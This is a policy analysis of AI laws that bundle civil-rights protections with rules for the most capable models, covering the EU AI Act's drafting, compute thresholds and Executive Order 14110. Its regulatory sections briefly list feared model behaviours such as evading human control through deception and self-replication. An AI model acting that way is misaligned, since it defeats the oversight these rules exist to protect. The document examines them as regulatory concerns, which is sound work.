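# AI policies that combine civil-rights protections with rules for the most capable models

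## The two kinds of rule and how one instrument can hold both

Laws on artificial intelligence have grown out of two concerns. The first is that when an employer, bank, police force or benefits office uses an AI system to help make a decision about someone, the decision may discriminate against that person or violate some other right. The second is that the most capable models might help somebody build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or might escape their developers' control. Mostly different people have worked on each concern, with civil-rights lawyers and data-protection officials on the first and machine-learning researchers and security specialists on the second.

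Some governments have put both concerns into a combined instrument, meaning a single law, order or code that contains both rights provisions and frontier provisions. The European Union did so in its AI Act of 2024. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, did the same for the federal government. South Korea enacted a combined law, Brazil's Senate passed one, and another died in Canada's Parliament. American states have more often legislated on one subject at a time. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful unequal treatment of, or effect on, a protected group that results from the use of an AI system. California passed a law in 2025 on the most capable models. It is not obvious in advance which approach serves either cause better, and people who care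 about only one cause have reason to wonder whether including the other helps or hinders it.

### Use on one side, capability on the other

Rights provisions are rules against discrimination and other violations of civil or fundamental rights. They usually apply based on how a system is used, so a program that sorts job applications is covered whether it runs in a data center or on an old laptop. Most of the duties fall on the organization that uses the system and the company that sells it for that use. The harm has an identifiable victim, who can complain or sue. Evidence of compliance comes from records of how the system treats people: selection rates by group, an assessment written before first use, notices to those affected, and proof that a competent human could overrule the system.

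Frontier provisions are rules on severe, large-scale risks from the most capable models. A model's capability, or the computation used to train it, usually triggers these rules, which can apply before anyone has decided what the model is for. The duty falls on the developer, and only a few companies in the world develop such models. Most of the harms have not happened, so a developer cannot use a record of past harm to show compliance. Instead, it uses tests for dangerous capabilities, a written plan for what it will do if a model fails one, security measures, and reports of serious incidents.

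On the rights side, American law has long allowed records to serve as proof of discrimination through the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, without proof of intent. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a North Carolina utility that required a high-school diploma and test scores for jobs that people with neither were already doing well. Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. The applicant must first show that a particular practice screens out a protected group at a higher rate. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

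Suppose a tool passes 100 of 200 male applicants and 70 of 200 female applicants. The rates are 50% and 35%, and their ratio is 0.70, below the four-fifths rule of thumb in the 1978 federal guidelines. Disparate-impact doctrine does not require anyone to know why the tool passes men at a higher rate. This makes it unusually well suited to AI, since the people who built the software often cannot explain its results. European law covers similar cases as indirect discrimination.

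### Counting operations

For frontier provisions, lawmakers wanted a trigger that a company could work out for itself, if possible before training ended. They settled on the compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training, above which a model falls under a rule. For a language model, engineers estimate the figure like this:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments of its training text. The six has a simple origin. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. Two operations plus four makes six. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

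6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

Meta reported similar dimensions for its Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The resulting training compute is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, above which the AI Act presumes that a model belongs to its top category, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It is a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110, above which developers had to report to the US government. To cross the US threshold, the developer would need to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens, or train one with about 1.1 trillion parameters on the same text.

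A compute threshold is a crude measure of danger. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, note that gains in reinforcement learning and computing efficiency had cast doubt on the EU threshold before regulators had properly used it. They add that a small system deep inside critical infrastructure may matter more than a huge model with little reach. The EU threshold is only a presumption, though, and the European Commission can also designate models below it.

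### One hiring tool, three companies

A software company might license the 400-billion-parameter model to build a product that reads CVs and ranks candidates, and a retailer in Lyon might buy that product to fill jobs in its shops. The AI Act lists hiring as a sensitive use, so the product is a high-risk AI system. That category carries strict duties, which the Act divides among the companies in the chain.

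The retailer is the "deployer". It must follow the tool maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" (wording reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*). It must also tell candidates that it is using such a system on them. It need not assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights, because that duty binds only public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of a few systems outside hiring, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act. A public hospital would have to write the assessment before using the same tool and send the results to the supervising authority. A candidate rejected by either employer has a right to complain and to receive an explanation of the decision,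 according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a reference edition of the law.

The tool maker is the "provider" of the system and has the heaviest civil-rights duties. It must show, through a procedure called a conformity assessment, that the product meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and it must look for bias and correct it. Finding bias is hard because a company cannot check whether its tool rejects more applicants of one ethnic origin unless it knows each applicant's origin, and data-protection law restricts the use of that information. The Act therefore lets providers of high-risk systems process such data under strict safeguards. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, extends this permission to deployers and to developers of other systems and models, according to its recitals (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*,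 2026). If the retailer built its own ranking tool on the model instead of using the vendor's, it would become a provider and take on these duties.

The model's developer may know nothing about its use in Lyon, but it must still document the model, give the tool maker information about it and keep a copyright policy. Because training the model took more than 10^25 operations, the developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do so. According to Gil Gasiola's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code's default risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offenses, and harmful manipulation, but not skewed hiring.

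So if the bias is in the underlying model, the firm with the clearest duty to find it is the tool maker, which did not train the model and may know little about its data. Hacker and colleagues point out that when a leading model is biased, the same error can spread through hiring, lending and content moderation at once, which is systemic in the ordinary sense. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, but it also requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. On the reading that Hacker and colleagues think prevails, although they would prefer a wider one, a risk qualifies only if the most advanced models make it markedly worse than older models do. Help with making a pathogen could meet that test, but a biased ranking of CVs probably could not, since much weaker models produce those too. The Code requires its signatories to consider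 risks to fundamental rights when they draw up their own lists of risks, so they may include discrimination, but nothing guarantees that they will, and an instrument with both kinds of rule can therefore still leave a gap between them.

The two halves also apply from different dates. Model developers' duties began in August 2025 for new models. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved the start of the retailer's duties to 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

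The same tool would face much simpler rules in the United States. Civil-rights law holds the employer liable for discriminatory hiring regardless of the software it uses, and courts have only begun to decide when the vendor is also liable. At 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the model would have been below the executive order's general reporting threshold.

### What it takes to undo each instrument

Combined instruments come in several legal forms, and a rule's chance of survival depends heavily on the form.

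| Form | Who can undo it | Can one part go alone? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | The president, with a signature | Yes. The president can revoke or amend any section |
| US statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each house over a veto | Yes. Congress can amend a part, and courts often strike an invalid part and keep the rest |
| EU regulation | The European Parliament and the Council of member-state governments, once the Commission has made a proposal | Yes, by the same procedure. The EU's court can also annul a part that the rest does not depend on |
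| Voluntary code | Each signatory, for itself | It depends on the code's structure and on what the regulator accepts |

None of these forms makes the two halves inseparable. Trump could have struck out the rights sections of Biden's order and kept the reporting duty for large models, or done the reverse. When both halves are lost together, somebody has chosen to drop both or has not bothered to separate them, so the explanation has to be political.

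In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws on the basis of disparate impact. The order did not change the employment statute, so a rejected applicant could still go to court, but could no longer expect a federal agency to take up the case. A president can thus weaken a statutory right considerably without repealing anything, so statutory protections are not entirely safe from executive orders.

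EU regulations are difficult to repeal but easier to postpone. The Digital Omnibus on AI went through the full legislative procedure and changed parts of the AI Act while leaving the rest in force. Reopening a law can also add rights protections. The same amendment that delayed the rules for high-risk systems also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

The Code of Practice has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Gil Gasiola observed that when the Code came out, it was unclear whether the Commission would let a company sign some chapters and not others. Requiring companies to sign the whole Code would have avoided fragmentation but might have discouraged companies from signing. A company that refuses to sign the Code, or withdraws its signature, must still meet its duties under the Act.

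### What political science predicts about packages

Political scientists have mostly studied bundling where it is most common, in budgets. *Hitching a Ride* (Krutz 2001) examines omnibus bills in the US Congress, which combine measures from unrelated policy areas. Typically such a bill has a nucleus that most members want or regard as unavoidable, and party leaders attach measures that would probably fail alone. Debate concentrates on the nucleus, and members and the president must accept or reject the whole bill. In 1985–86 Congress wanted to renew the Small Business Administration, but President Ronald Reagan wanted to abolish it and promised a veto. Leaders put the renewal into a larger bill containing measures Reagan favored, and he signed it. Of 3,190 seriously considered bills between 1979 and 1994, 16% were attached to omnibus bills, and nearly all the omnibus bills in the study became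 law.

That success rate overstates how much packaging helps measures pass, because leaders build the packages they expect to pass. Krutz also finds that very prominent measures are seldom attached to larger bills, since members and presidents want to examine them separately. A dull reauthorization can go unnoticed in a large bill, but by 2023 it would have been hard to include anything about AI without drawing attention.

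Vote trading needs people who care about different things with different intensity, but it doesn't need a popular nucleus. *Legislative Package Deals in EU Decision-Making* (Kardasheva, 2009) reviews this line of theory. In a hypothetical chamber of 100 members, suppose 35 each value rights provisions at +5 and frontier provisions at −1, 30 have the reverse values, and the remaining 35 dislike both. In separate votes, rights provisions lose 35 to 65 and frontier provisions lose 30 to 70. Combined in a single vote, they pass, because the package is worth +4 to each of 65 members. If the 30 supporters of frontier provisions instead valued rights provisions at −6, the package would be worth −1 to each of them, and it would fail with 35 votes.

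Combining the two is riskier for a half that could have passed by itself. If 60 of 100 members favor the frontier provisions, but 15 of them would vote against any bill that included the rights provisions, the combined bill keeps only 45 of those votes. The rights provisions must then bring in at least six new votes to restore a majority. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) makes the general point about international bargaining that adding an issue can create or enlarge the room for agreement but can also shrink or destroy it.

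Kardasheva found that the European Parliament and Council settled around 25% of EU legislation between 1999 and 2007 through informal package deals of this kind, more often when money was at stake or the matter was urgent. *Time is of the essence*, a study of 599 contested EU acts from 1999 to 2009, found that trades within a single proposal sped up lawmaking, while packages spanning several proposals slowed it. A combined AI law is a single proposal, so on this evidence the EU had some reason to expect one text to be agreed faster than two linked ones.

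Most of this theory is about getting a law passed, but the fate of AI rules has often depended on what happened later. Kardasheva's review is less encouraging about that stage. When legislators trade votes in sequence, whoever gets their half first can abandon the other side. A single vote on everything removes that temptation, but it doesn't bind the next parliament, whose members never made the bargain. An executive order involves no vote, so any protection it gets from a coalition has to come from groups willing to defend it afterwards.

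Combining the two kinds of AI rule in one package could protect both by widening the coalition behind them. If so, groups that care about one half should defend the other, or at least refuse to trade it away. A package could also help a half with weak support pass because attention and enthusiasm are focused elsewhere. Evidence of this would be a provision that survives in a package with little debate but fails when proposed alone. Shared institutions could also protect both halves. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers of the largest models, must also write the questionnaire that public hospitals and others will fill in for fundamental-rights assessments. An opponent of one task who wanted to close the office would also face opposition from defenders of the other.

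Civil-rights protections and rules for the most capable models could also compete for staff and attention if the same office handles both. Time its staff spend on one is unavailable for the other, and people who understand AI are scarce in any government. If the two do compete, deadlines should slip on one side while work proceeds on the other.

A package also gives the opponents of both halves the same target. Employers, banks and police forces have reasons to resist rights provisions, and model developers and their investors have reasons to resist frontier provisions. Krutz notes that an election challenger can pick the least popular part of an omnibus bill and attack a member who voted for the whole. If this hypothesis holds for AI, attacks that name only one half should bring down both. A package is also a single point of failure, even without hostility to either half in particular, because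 one signature can end an order and one early election can kill a bill, along with everything in it.

The last danger is that supporters under pressure may give up the provisions they care about less to keep the ones they care about more, either before adoption or when somebody reopens the text. A deal that weakened one half of the instrument and left the other intact would be evidence of this.

These hypotheses are difficult to tell apart because there are so few cases, and all of them were exposed to elections and lobbying that would have happened anyway. A hostile president could have revoked two separate orders on the same day. The failure of a combined instrument is therefore evidence against combining the two kinds of rule only if there is evidence that opposition to one half brought down the other.

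## How the EU AI Act came to cover both, 2021–2024

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 as a law that regulated AI according to its use. The draft banned four practices: manipulating people with subliminal techniques, exploiting the vulnerability of children or disabled people, "social scoring" by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police in public places, which mostly means facial recognition. The police ban had exceptions from the start. The draft also set strict rules for high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring, credit, policing and border control. General-purpose models had no category of their own, as Gil Gasiola notes. A language model would have faced the strict rules only if someone built it into a product for a listed use.

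The proposal worked like EU product-safety law. A maker would have to show that a product met set requirements before selling it, whether the danger was an electric shock or an unfair rejection. The Commission relied mainly on the EU's power to regulate the single market, and used its data-protection power only for the limits on police biometrics. Fundamental rights were among the interests that products must not harm, but the proposal gave people no way to complain under the Act if a system violated their rights.

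### The Council adds general-purpose systems

The member-state governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, first moved towards exempting general-purpose AI. Slovenia chaired the negotiations in the second half of 2021 and drafted a clause under which selling a general-purpose system would not in itself bring it under the Act. France took over in January 2022 and reversed course. In its May draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), France added three articles on such systems, saying the law had to clarify the roles of the companies that contribute to an AI product.

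The Council of the EU adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The position would have applied some of the requirements for high-risk systems to any general-purpose system that might become part of one, but only after the Commission had specified how in a further legal act. According to the Council's note to ministers, this procedure gave governments "the final say". A developer could also have avoided the requirements by excluding every high-risk use in its instructions.

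The Council was worried about models that ended up inside hiring or policing tools, and in effect it extended the rights provisions up the supply chain. None of this was specific to frontier models, since the same duties would have applied to a very powerful model as to a weak one.

The Council's position strengthened some rights protections and weakened others. It extended the social-scoring ban to private companies, protected people who were vulnerable because of poverty, and let anyone complain to a regulator about a breach of the Act. But it also excluded national security entirely, widened the exceptions for live facial recognition, and removed three uses from the high-risk list: deepfake detection by police, large-scale crime analytics, and checks on travel documents. It added life and health insurance and critical digital infrastructure to the list.

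### Two camps ask for rules on models

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, had been urging the EU to cover general-purpose AI since 2021. Besides warning of catastrophe, it argued that if the law regulated only the final product, a small European firm would be responsible for flaws in a model it could not inspect or repair.

AI ethics researchers reached a similar conclusion from the evidence on bias. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, published a brief signed by more than 50 experts and organizations, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. The signatories argued that regulators had to look at a model's development as well as its use, because harms can enter a model with its training data and spread to every product built on it. They also objected to the Council's exemption, saying that a developer should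 not be able to escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer.

The two camps were not natural allies. Two weeks earlier, Gebru and three co-authors had attacked the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, for dwelling on hypothetical dangers and ignoring present ones. But both camps wanted the AI Act to bind model developers, which is some evidence that combining civil-rights protections with rules for the most capable models widens the coalition. They disagreed about what the rules should contain. The ethics researchers wanted scrutiny of general-purpose models broadly, while The Future Society, a think tank closer to the safety camp, proposed tiers in September 2023, with the heaviest duties on the most capable models.

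### Parliament writes rights into the model rules

In the European Parliament, two committees handled the bill jointly. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, led for the internal-market committee, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led for the civil-liberties committee. After an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, they and ten colleagues promised rules specifically for powerful general-purpose models.

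Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28. It would have regulated "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. All developers of these models would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and to examine their training data for bias. These duties did not depend on a compute threshold or on the model's eventual use.

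Parliament's version of the Act joined the two subjects more closely than any other. It would have required foundation-model developers to look for discrimination and threats to safety in the same assessment. However, the duties it proposed did little to address extreme risks. They didn't single out biological weapons or loss of control, and they put a small university model under much the same rules as a leading commercial one.

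Parliament wanted to restrict uses of AI much more than the Council did. It wanted to ban live facial recognition in public with no exceptions, as well as predictive policing, the scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and schools. It also introduced the fundamental rights impact assessment, a written study that almost any organization would have had to complete before using a high-risk system.

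### The compute threshold arrives in October

Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated to reconcile their drafts in closed meetings called "trilogues", where the frontier provisions took shape. In a note of 17 October 2023, the Council of the EU (2023) set out possible compromises, or "landing zones", that Spain had prepared as the Council's new chair.

The note split foundation models into two levels. All developers would document their models, evaluate them and give information to the companies building on them, partly so that those companies could avoid violating fundamental rights. Developers of "very capable" models would also have outside testers try to make the models misbehave (red-teaming), undergo checks by independent auditors, and assess systemic risks. The note's examples of systemic risks were threats to life or public health and mass disinformation, and did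 not include discrimination.

Training compute would serve as a stand-in for capability, because nobody had a reliable way to predict what the next generation of models could do. A developer whose model exceeded the compute threshold could argue that it was not very capable, and the EU's planned AI Office could apply the rules to a dangerous model below the threshold.

Spain also proposed a third category, for general-purpose systems with 10,000 registered business users or 45 million individual ones. Their providers would have had to assess risks because of the systems' reach, so the category could have covered a widely used system that gave biased answers even if its underlying model was mediocre. The final Act does not include this category, but one of its annexes lists 10,000 business users as a sign of high impact that the Commission considers when it designates models.

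Elsewhere in the note, Spain offered Parliament an exchange on police powers. Parliament would drop some of its bans, and the uses they covered would be classified as high-risk instead, possibly with extra safeguards.

### France, Germany and Italy object

The model rules looked close to settled until November, when France and Germany, soon joined by Italy, asked to remove binding rules on foundation models from the Act. Parliament's team walked out of a meeting on 10 November. The French and German governments feared for domestic companies such as the Paris start-up Mistral, according to *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, a report by IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, told IAPP that when he left the meeting he would have put the Act's chances at 10% at most, but that five days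 later he was back to 50%.

France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper (Table.Media, *AI Act*, 2023). They argued that the risk lay in how people applied AI and not in the technology (Digital Watch, *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*). The Commission's original proposal rested on the same reasoning, which would have left the Act with rights provisions and almost nothing on the most capable models. Under the three governments' plan, developers would have published data sheets that included the results of bias studies, but would at first have faced no penalties (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*).

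A group of AI experts warned the German government on 28 November that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a historic failure. According to *AI Act at risk* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission tried to rescue the talks with a text that kept the two levels but weakened the duties. Time was short because Spain's Council presidency ended in December and Europeans would elect a new Parliament the following June.

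The dispute also took up time. A post on Project DISCO, a technology-industry blog, complained that after weeks of argument about foundation models, there might be no time left to discuss the biometric bans properly. The post favored weaker bans, so it is not a neutral source, but defenders of the bans had the same few weeks to make their case.

### Three days in December

The last trilogue opened on the afternoon of 6 December 2023. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reports that the negotiators had provisional terms on general-purpose models by early the next morning, but that disagreement over police powers then held up the deal. The talks broke off after 22 hours. Eunews' *Non bastano 22 ore, il trilogo sull'atto Ue sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2023) reported that Parliament was then under pressure to accept the Council's police exemptions almost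 in full.

The German news site netzpolitik.org later published the Council's proposed text, which was headed "final deal". It would have let police use biometric data to sort people by race, religion or sexual orientation if the trait was directly linked to a specific crime or threat. Henning's *The Member States' Wish List* cites reports that Tudorache and Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of the Social Democrats in Parliament, supported the Council's demands for at least part of the talks. Benifei, a member of García's group, opposed the demands. Parliament's negotiators eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands with more bans.

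Negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December 2023. It settled principles and left much of the wording to officials, which Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* (2023) calls unusual in EU lawmaking. Ambassadors from all member states, including France, Germany and Italy, approved the resulting text in February 2024. Parliament passed it on 13 March and the Council on 21 May, and the EU published it on 12 July, according to European Sources Online.

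### The rights provisions as adopted

Article 5 of the Act banned eight practices, twice as many as the Commission had proposed. Several of the bans are narrower than they sound:

- **Manipulation and exploitation.** These two bans apply only where the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.
- **Social scoring.** The ban covers companies as well as governments. The score must lead to treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to the setting the data came from.
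- **Predicting crime.** Police may not assess a person's risk of offending solely from a profile or personality traits. They may use such a tool to support a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime.
- **Scraping faces.** Nobody may build a facial-recognition database by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras.
- **Emotion recognition.** Employers and schools may not use it, except for medical or safety reasons. Police and border guards may.
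- **Biometric categorization.** Systems may not infer traits such as race, politics or sexual orientation from people's bodies, but the ban spares some sorting of biometric data by police.
- **Live identification by police.** Officers may use it in public to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime. A country must first pass a law allowing it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use, afterwards if the matter is urgent.

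The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for national security, whoever operates it. The Council introduced this exclusion, which matters a good deal for surveillance because the line between policing and national security is often unclear.

The high-risk list, Annex III, kept the Commission's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. All three of the Council's deletions stood, and so did a version of its exemption for AI with little influence on a decision. A system on the list is not high-risk if, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which rules out CV-ranking tools.

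Negotiators sharply narrowed the requirement to assess an AI system's impact on fundamental rights. Article 27 applies only to public bodies, private firms providing public services, and organizations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. *Recital 96* lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services. AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure is exempt, even when a public body uses it.

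An organization that must write an assessment describes how and how often it will use the system, who may be affected, what could harm them, who will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong. It then notifies the regulator. Parliament's version would also have required organizations to involve representatives of the people affected in most cases, and to abandon the system if they could find no way to reduce the risks. The adopted article contains neither requirement. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 is only a minimum, which would let national authorities demand more from public bodies.

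### The frontier provisions as adopted

Article 51 puts a model in the top category, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can change this threshold without a new law if chips or algorithms improve (European Commission, *Article 51*). A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model doesn't belong in the category.

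Article 55 gives developers of these models four extra duties. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and cyberattack. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) charts these duties beside the documentation duties for all models. Article 55 does not include the independent auditors described in the October note.

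Discrimination counts as a systemic risk only if it meets the definition in Article 3(65). The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to interests that include public health, safety and fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the models.

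Recital 110 of the preamble is broader than the article. It lists "discriminatory content" among possible systemic risks and says fairness influences those risks (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 110*). It also lists harmful bias and discrimination alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. Read alone, the recital would include discrimination, but it can only help a court interpret the article, not override it, and the article uses the word "specific". The drafters therefore left room for two readings, and civil-society groups and developers fought over them when experts drafted the Code of Practice.

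The model rules also cover fundamental rights through incident reporting, though this gets less attention. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If a developer learns that its model has caused such a breach, there is a good argument that the developer must report it, even if it never listed discrimination as a risk in advance.

The frontier provisions are much better suited to extreme risks than Parliament's text of June 2023. They apply to the few developers whose models might pose such risks, and they cover security and incidents. But they are worse for civil rights. Parliament had wanted developers of every foundation model to check their training data for bias, whereas the provisions only require them to document what they did about it. Developers of ordinary models have no general duty to reduce risks to fundamental rights.

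Under the Act's original timetable, the model rules were to start a year before most high-risk rules, a gap that the Digital Omnibus on AI later widened. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from a German workplace-safety body, the bans would apply from 2 February 2025 and most other rules from 2 August 2026, including those for the uses in Annex III. The model rules would apply from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine model developers until August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, would apply from August 2027.

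### Did negotiators trade police limits for model rules?

Parliament got binding model rules but not its total ban on live facial recognition, and it may have given up the ban to get the rules. The order of events in December fits this explanation, because once Parliament had provisional terms on models, it had something to lose if the talks collapsed over policing. Tudorache had also told IAPP in November that the disputes over models, police powers and enforcement were "interlinked" and had to be solved in parallel.

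Comparing the drafts makes a direct swap look less likely:

| Subject | Parliament, June 2023 | Spain's compromise, October 2023 | Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police | Total ban | Ban with exceptions, including for suspects in 16 kinds of crime | Ban with exceptions, including for suspects in 16 kinds of crime |
| Police searches of recorded video | Court approval, serious crimes only | Approval or notification for targeted searches | Approval for targeted searches, none to identify a first suspect |
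| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, borders, work and schools | Limited ban in all four, or in work and schools only | Ban in work and schools |
| Predictive policing | Ban | Ban on restricting rights solely because of an AI prediction | Ban on predictions based solely on profiling or personality |
| Foundation models | Risk duties for all | Extra duties for the most capable, with independent audits | Extra duties for the most capable, without independent audits |

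Parliament does not seem to have conceded police powers in December to get the model rules. Such a trade should have loosened the police rules between October and the final text, but for the most part they stayed close to what Spain had suggested in October, before France and Germany objected strongly to the model rules. In one respect they became stricter during the final talks. The Council's December text allowed live identification of suspects in 19 kinds of crime, and the Act dropped computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods from that list. The model rules became weaker after October, which would be strange if Parliament had just made a large concession to strengthen them.

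The opposing governments also wanted different things. Germany was one of the three that resisted rules on AI models, but its governing parties had promised in their 2021 coalition agreement that EU law should rule out biometric recognition in public spaces. Looser rules for police therefore gave Germany little reason to accept the model rules, though they may have mattered more to France, which wanted leeway on both policing and models.

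Spain's October note does record an offer to trade, but within the rights provisions. Parliament would accept fewer bans in return for more uses classed as high-risk and more safeguards, and it largely took that offer. Accounts of the final days also suggest that Parliament gave way on policing for a simpler reason, to get the law agreed in time. Henning points out that García's party governed Spain and wanted the Spanish presidency to end with a success. With an election coming, many members feared having no law at all. A deadline like that puts pressure on every part of a combined law, so Parliament might have yielded on policing as readily to save the high-risk rules as to save the model rules.

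A trade is more plausible for the impact assessment. Limiting it reduced the burden on private companies, so governments worried about such burdens had reason to want both a limited assessment and lighter model rules. The comparison of drafts shows that Parliament gave up most of the assessment duty, but not when it did so or what, if anything, it got in return.

The rest of the negotiation was private. Tudorache and Zenner spoke to IAPP three weeks before the final talks, and neither described an exchange of police powers for model rules. The leaked Council text records what governments demanded but not what they offered on other subjects. Officials wrote much of the final wording after the December deal, so some concessions may date from the following weeks. The Council's instructions to its negotiators for 6 to 8 December, or notes from people present, could show whether either side made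 agreement on one subject conditional on the other. The drafts and press accounts indicate that the deadline linked the two subjects, but they don't prove a direct trade of police limits for model rules.

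## What Executive Order 14110 ordered, October 2023 to 2024

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It covered more subjects than the EU's AI Act, including immigration, patents and jobs as well as safety and civil rights. *By the Numbers* (2023), an analysis by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts 150 separate requirements. HAI's tracker lists 30 of them under Section 4, on safety and security, and 14 under Section 7, on equity and civil rights.

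Nearly all of the order's 150 requirements were instructions to federal agencies. A company, landlord or employer had to do something new only if an agency had the legal power to demand it.

### Reports on the largest models

The main frontier provisions concerned dual-use foundation models. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines these as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and can be used in many fields. They must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that they would, at tasks that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model can still meet the definition if its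 developer has added safeguards that make it refuse such requests.

Because most of this definition depends on what the finished model can do, the order left the technical details to the Secretary of Commerce and set interim compute thresholds. Developers had to report on any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Owners had to report any computing cluster whose machines were in one data center, had connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory together perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

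The model and cluster thresholds fit together. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of the threshold size would reach the general threshold for a model in:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Real training runs might achieve 40% of theoretical speed, so training a reportable model on a cluster just large enough to require reporting would take about 29 days. Such a cluster needs around 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chips of 2023, if they calculate at 16-bit precision. The government would therefore learn from the cluster reports who could train a reportable model within about a month, even if the owner had not announced a plan to do so.

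Developers usually train models of DNA and proteins with far less computation than language models, so the order set a lower threshold for biological models, which the general threshold would not have covered. EvolutionaryScale, an American start-up, reported using about 10^24 operations to train its protein model ESM3 in 2024, which is ten times the biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one.

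No existing model reached the general threshold when Biden signed the order. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024), a Congressional Research Service guide, cites estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 fell just below it. But the reporting duty also applied to companies that intended to develop a dual-use foundation model, so the government could learn about a training run before it began.

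Developers had to report three kinds of information. The first was their training plans, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. The second was who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how developers secured them. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model and strip out its safeguards. The third was the results of red-team tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidance on such tests. Until NIST did so, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: helping people outside governments to obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

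These duties only required companies to disclose information. The order didn't require a company to test whether its model could help with biological weapons, so a company that had never run the test had no results to report. The order also set no minimum security standard for model weights and didn't let the Commerce Department stop a release. In these respects it was weaker than the AI Act's duties for the most capable models.

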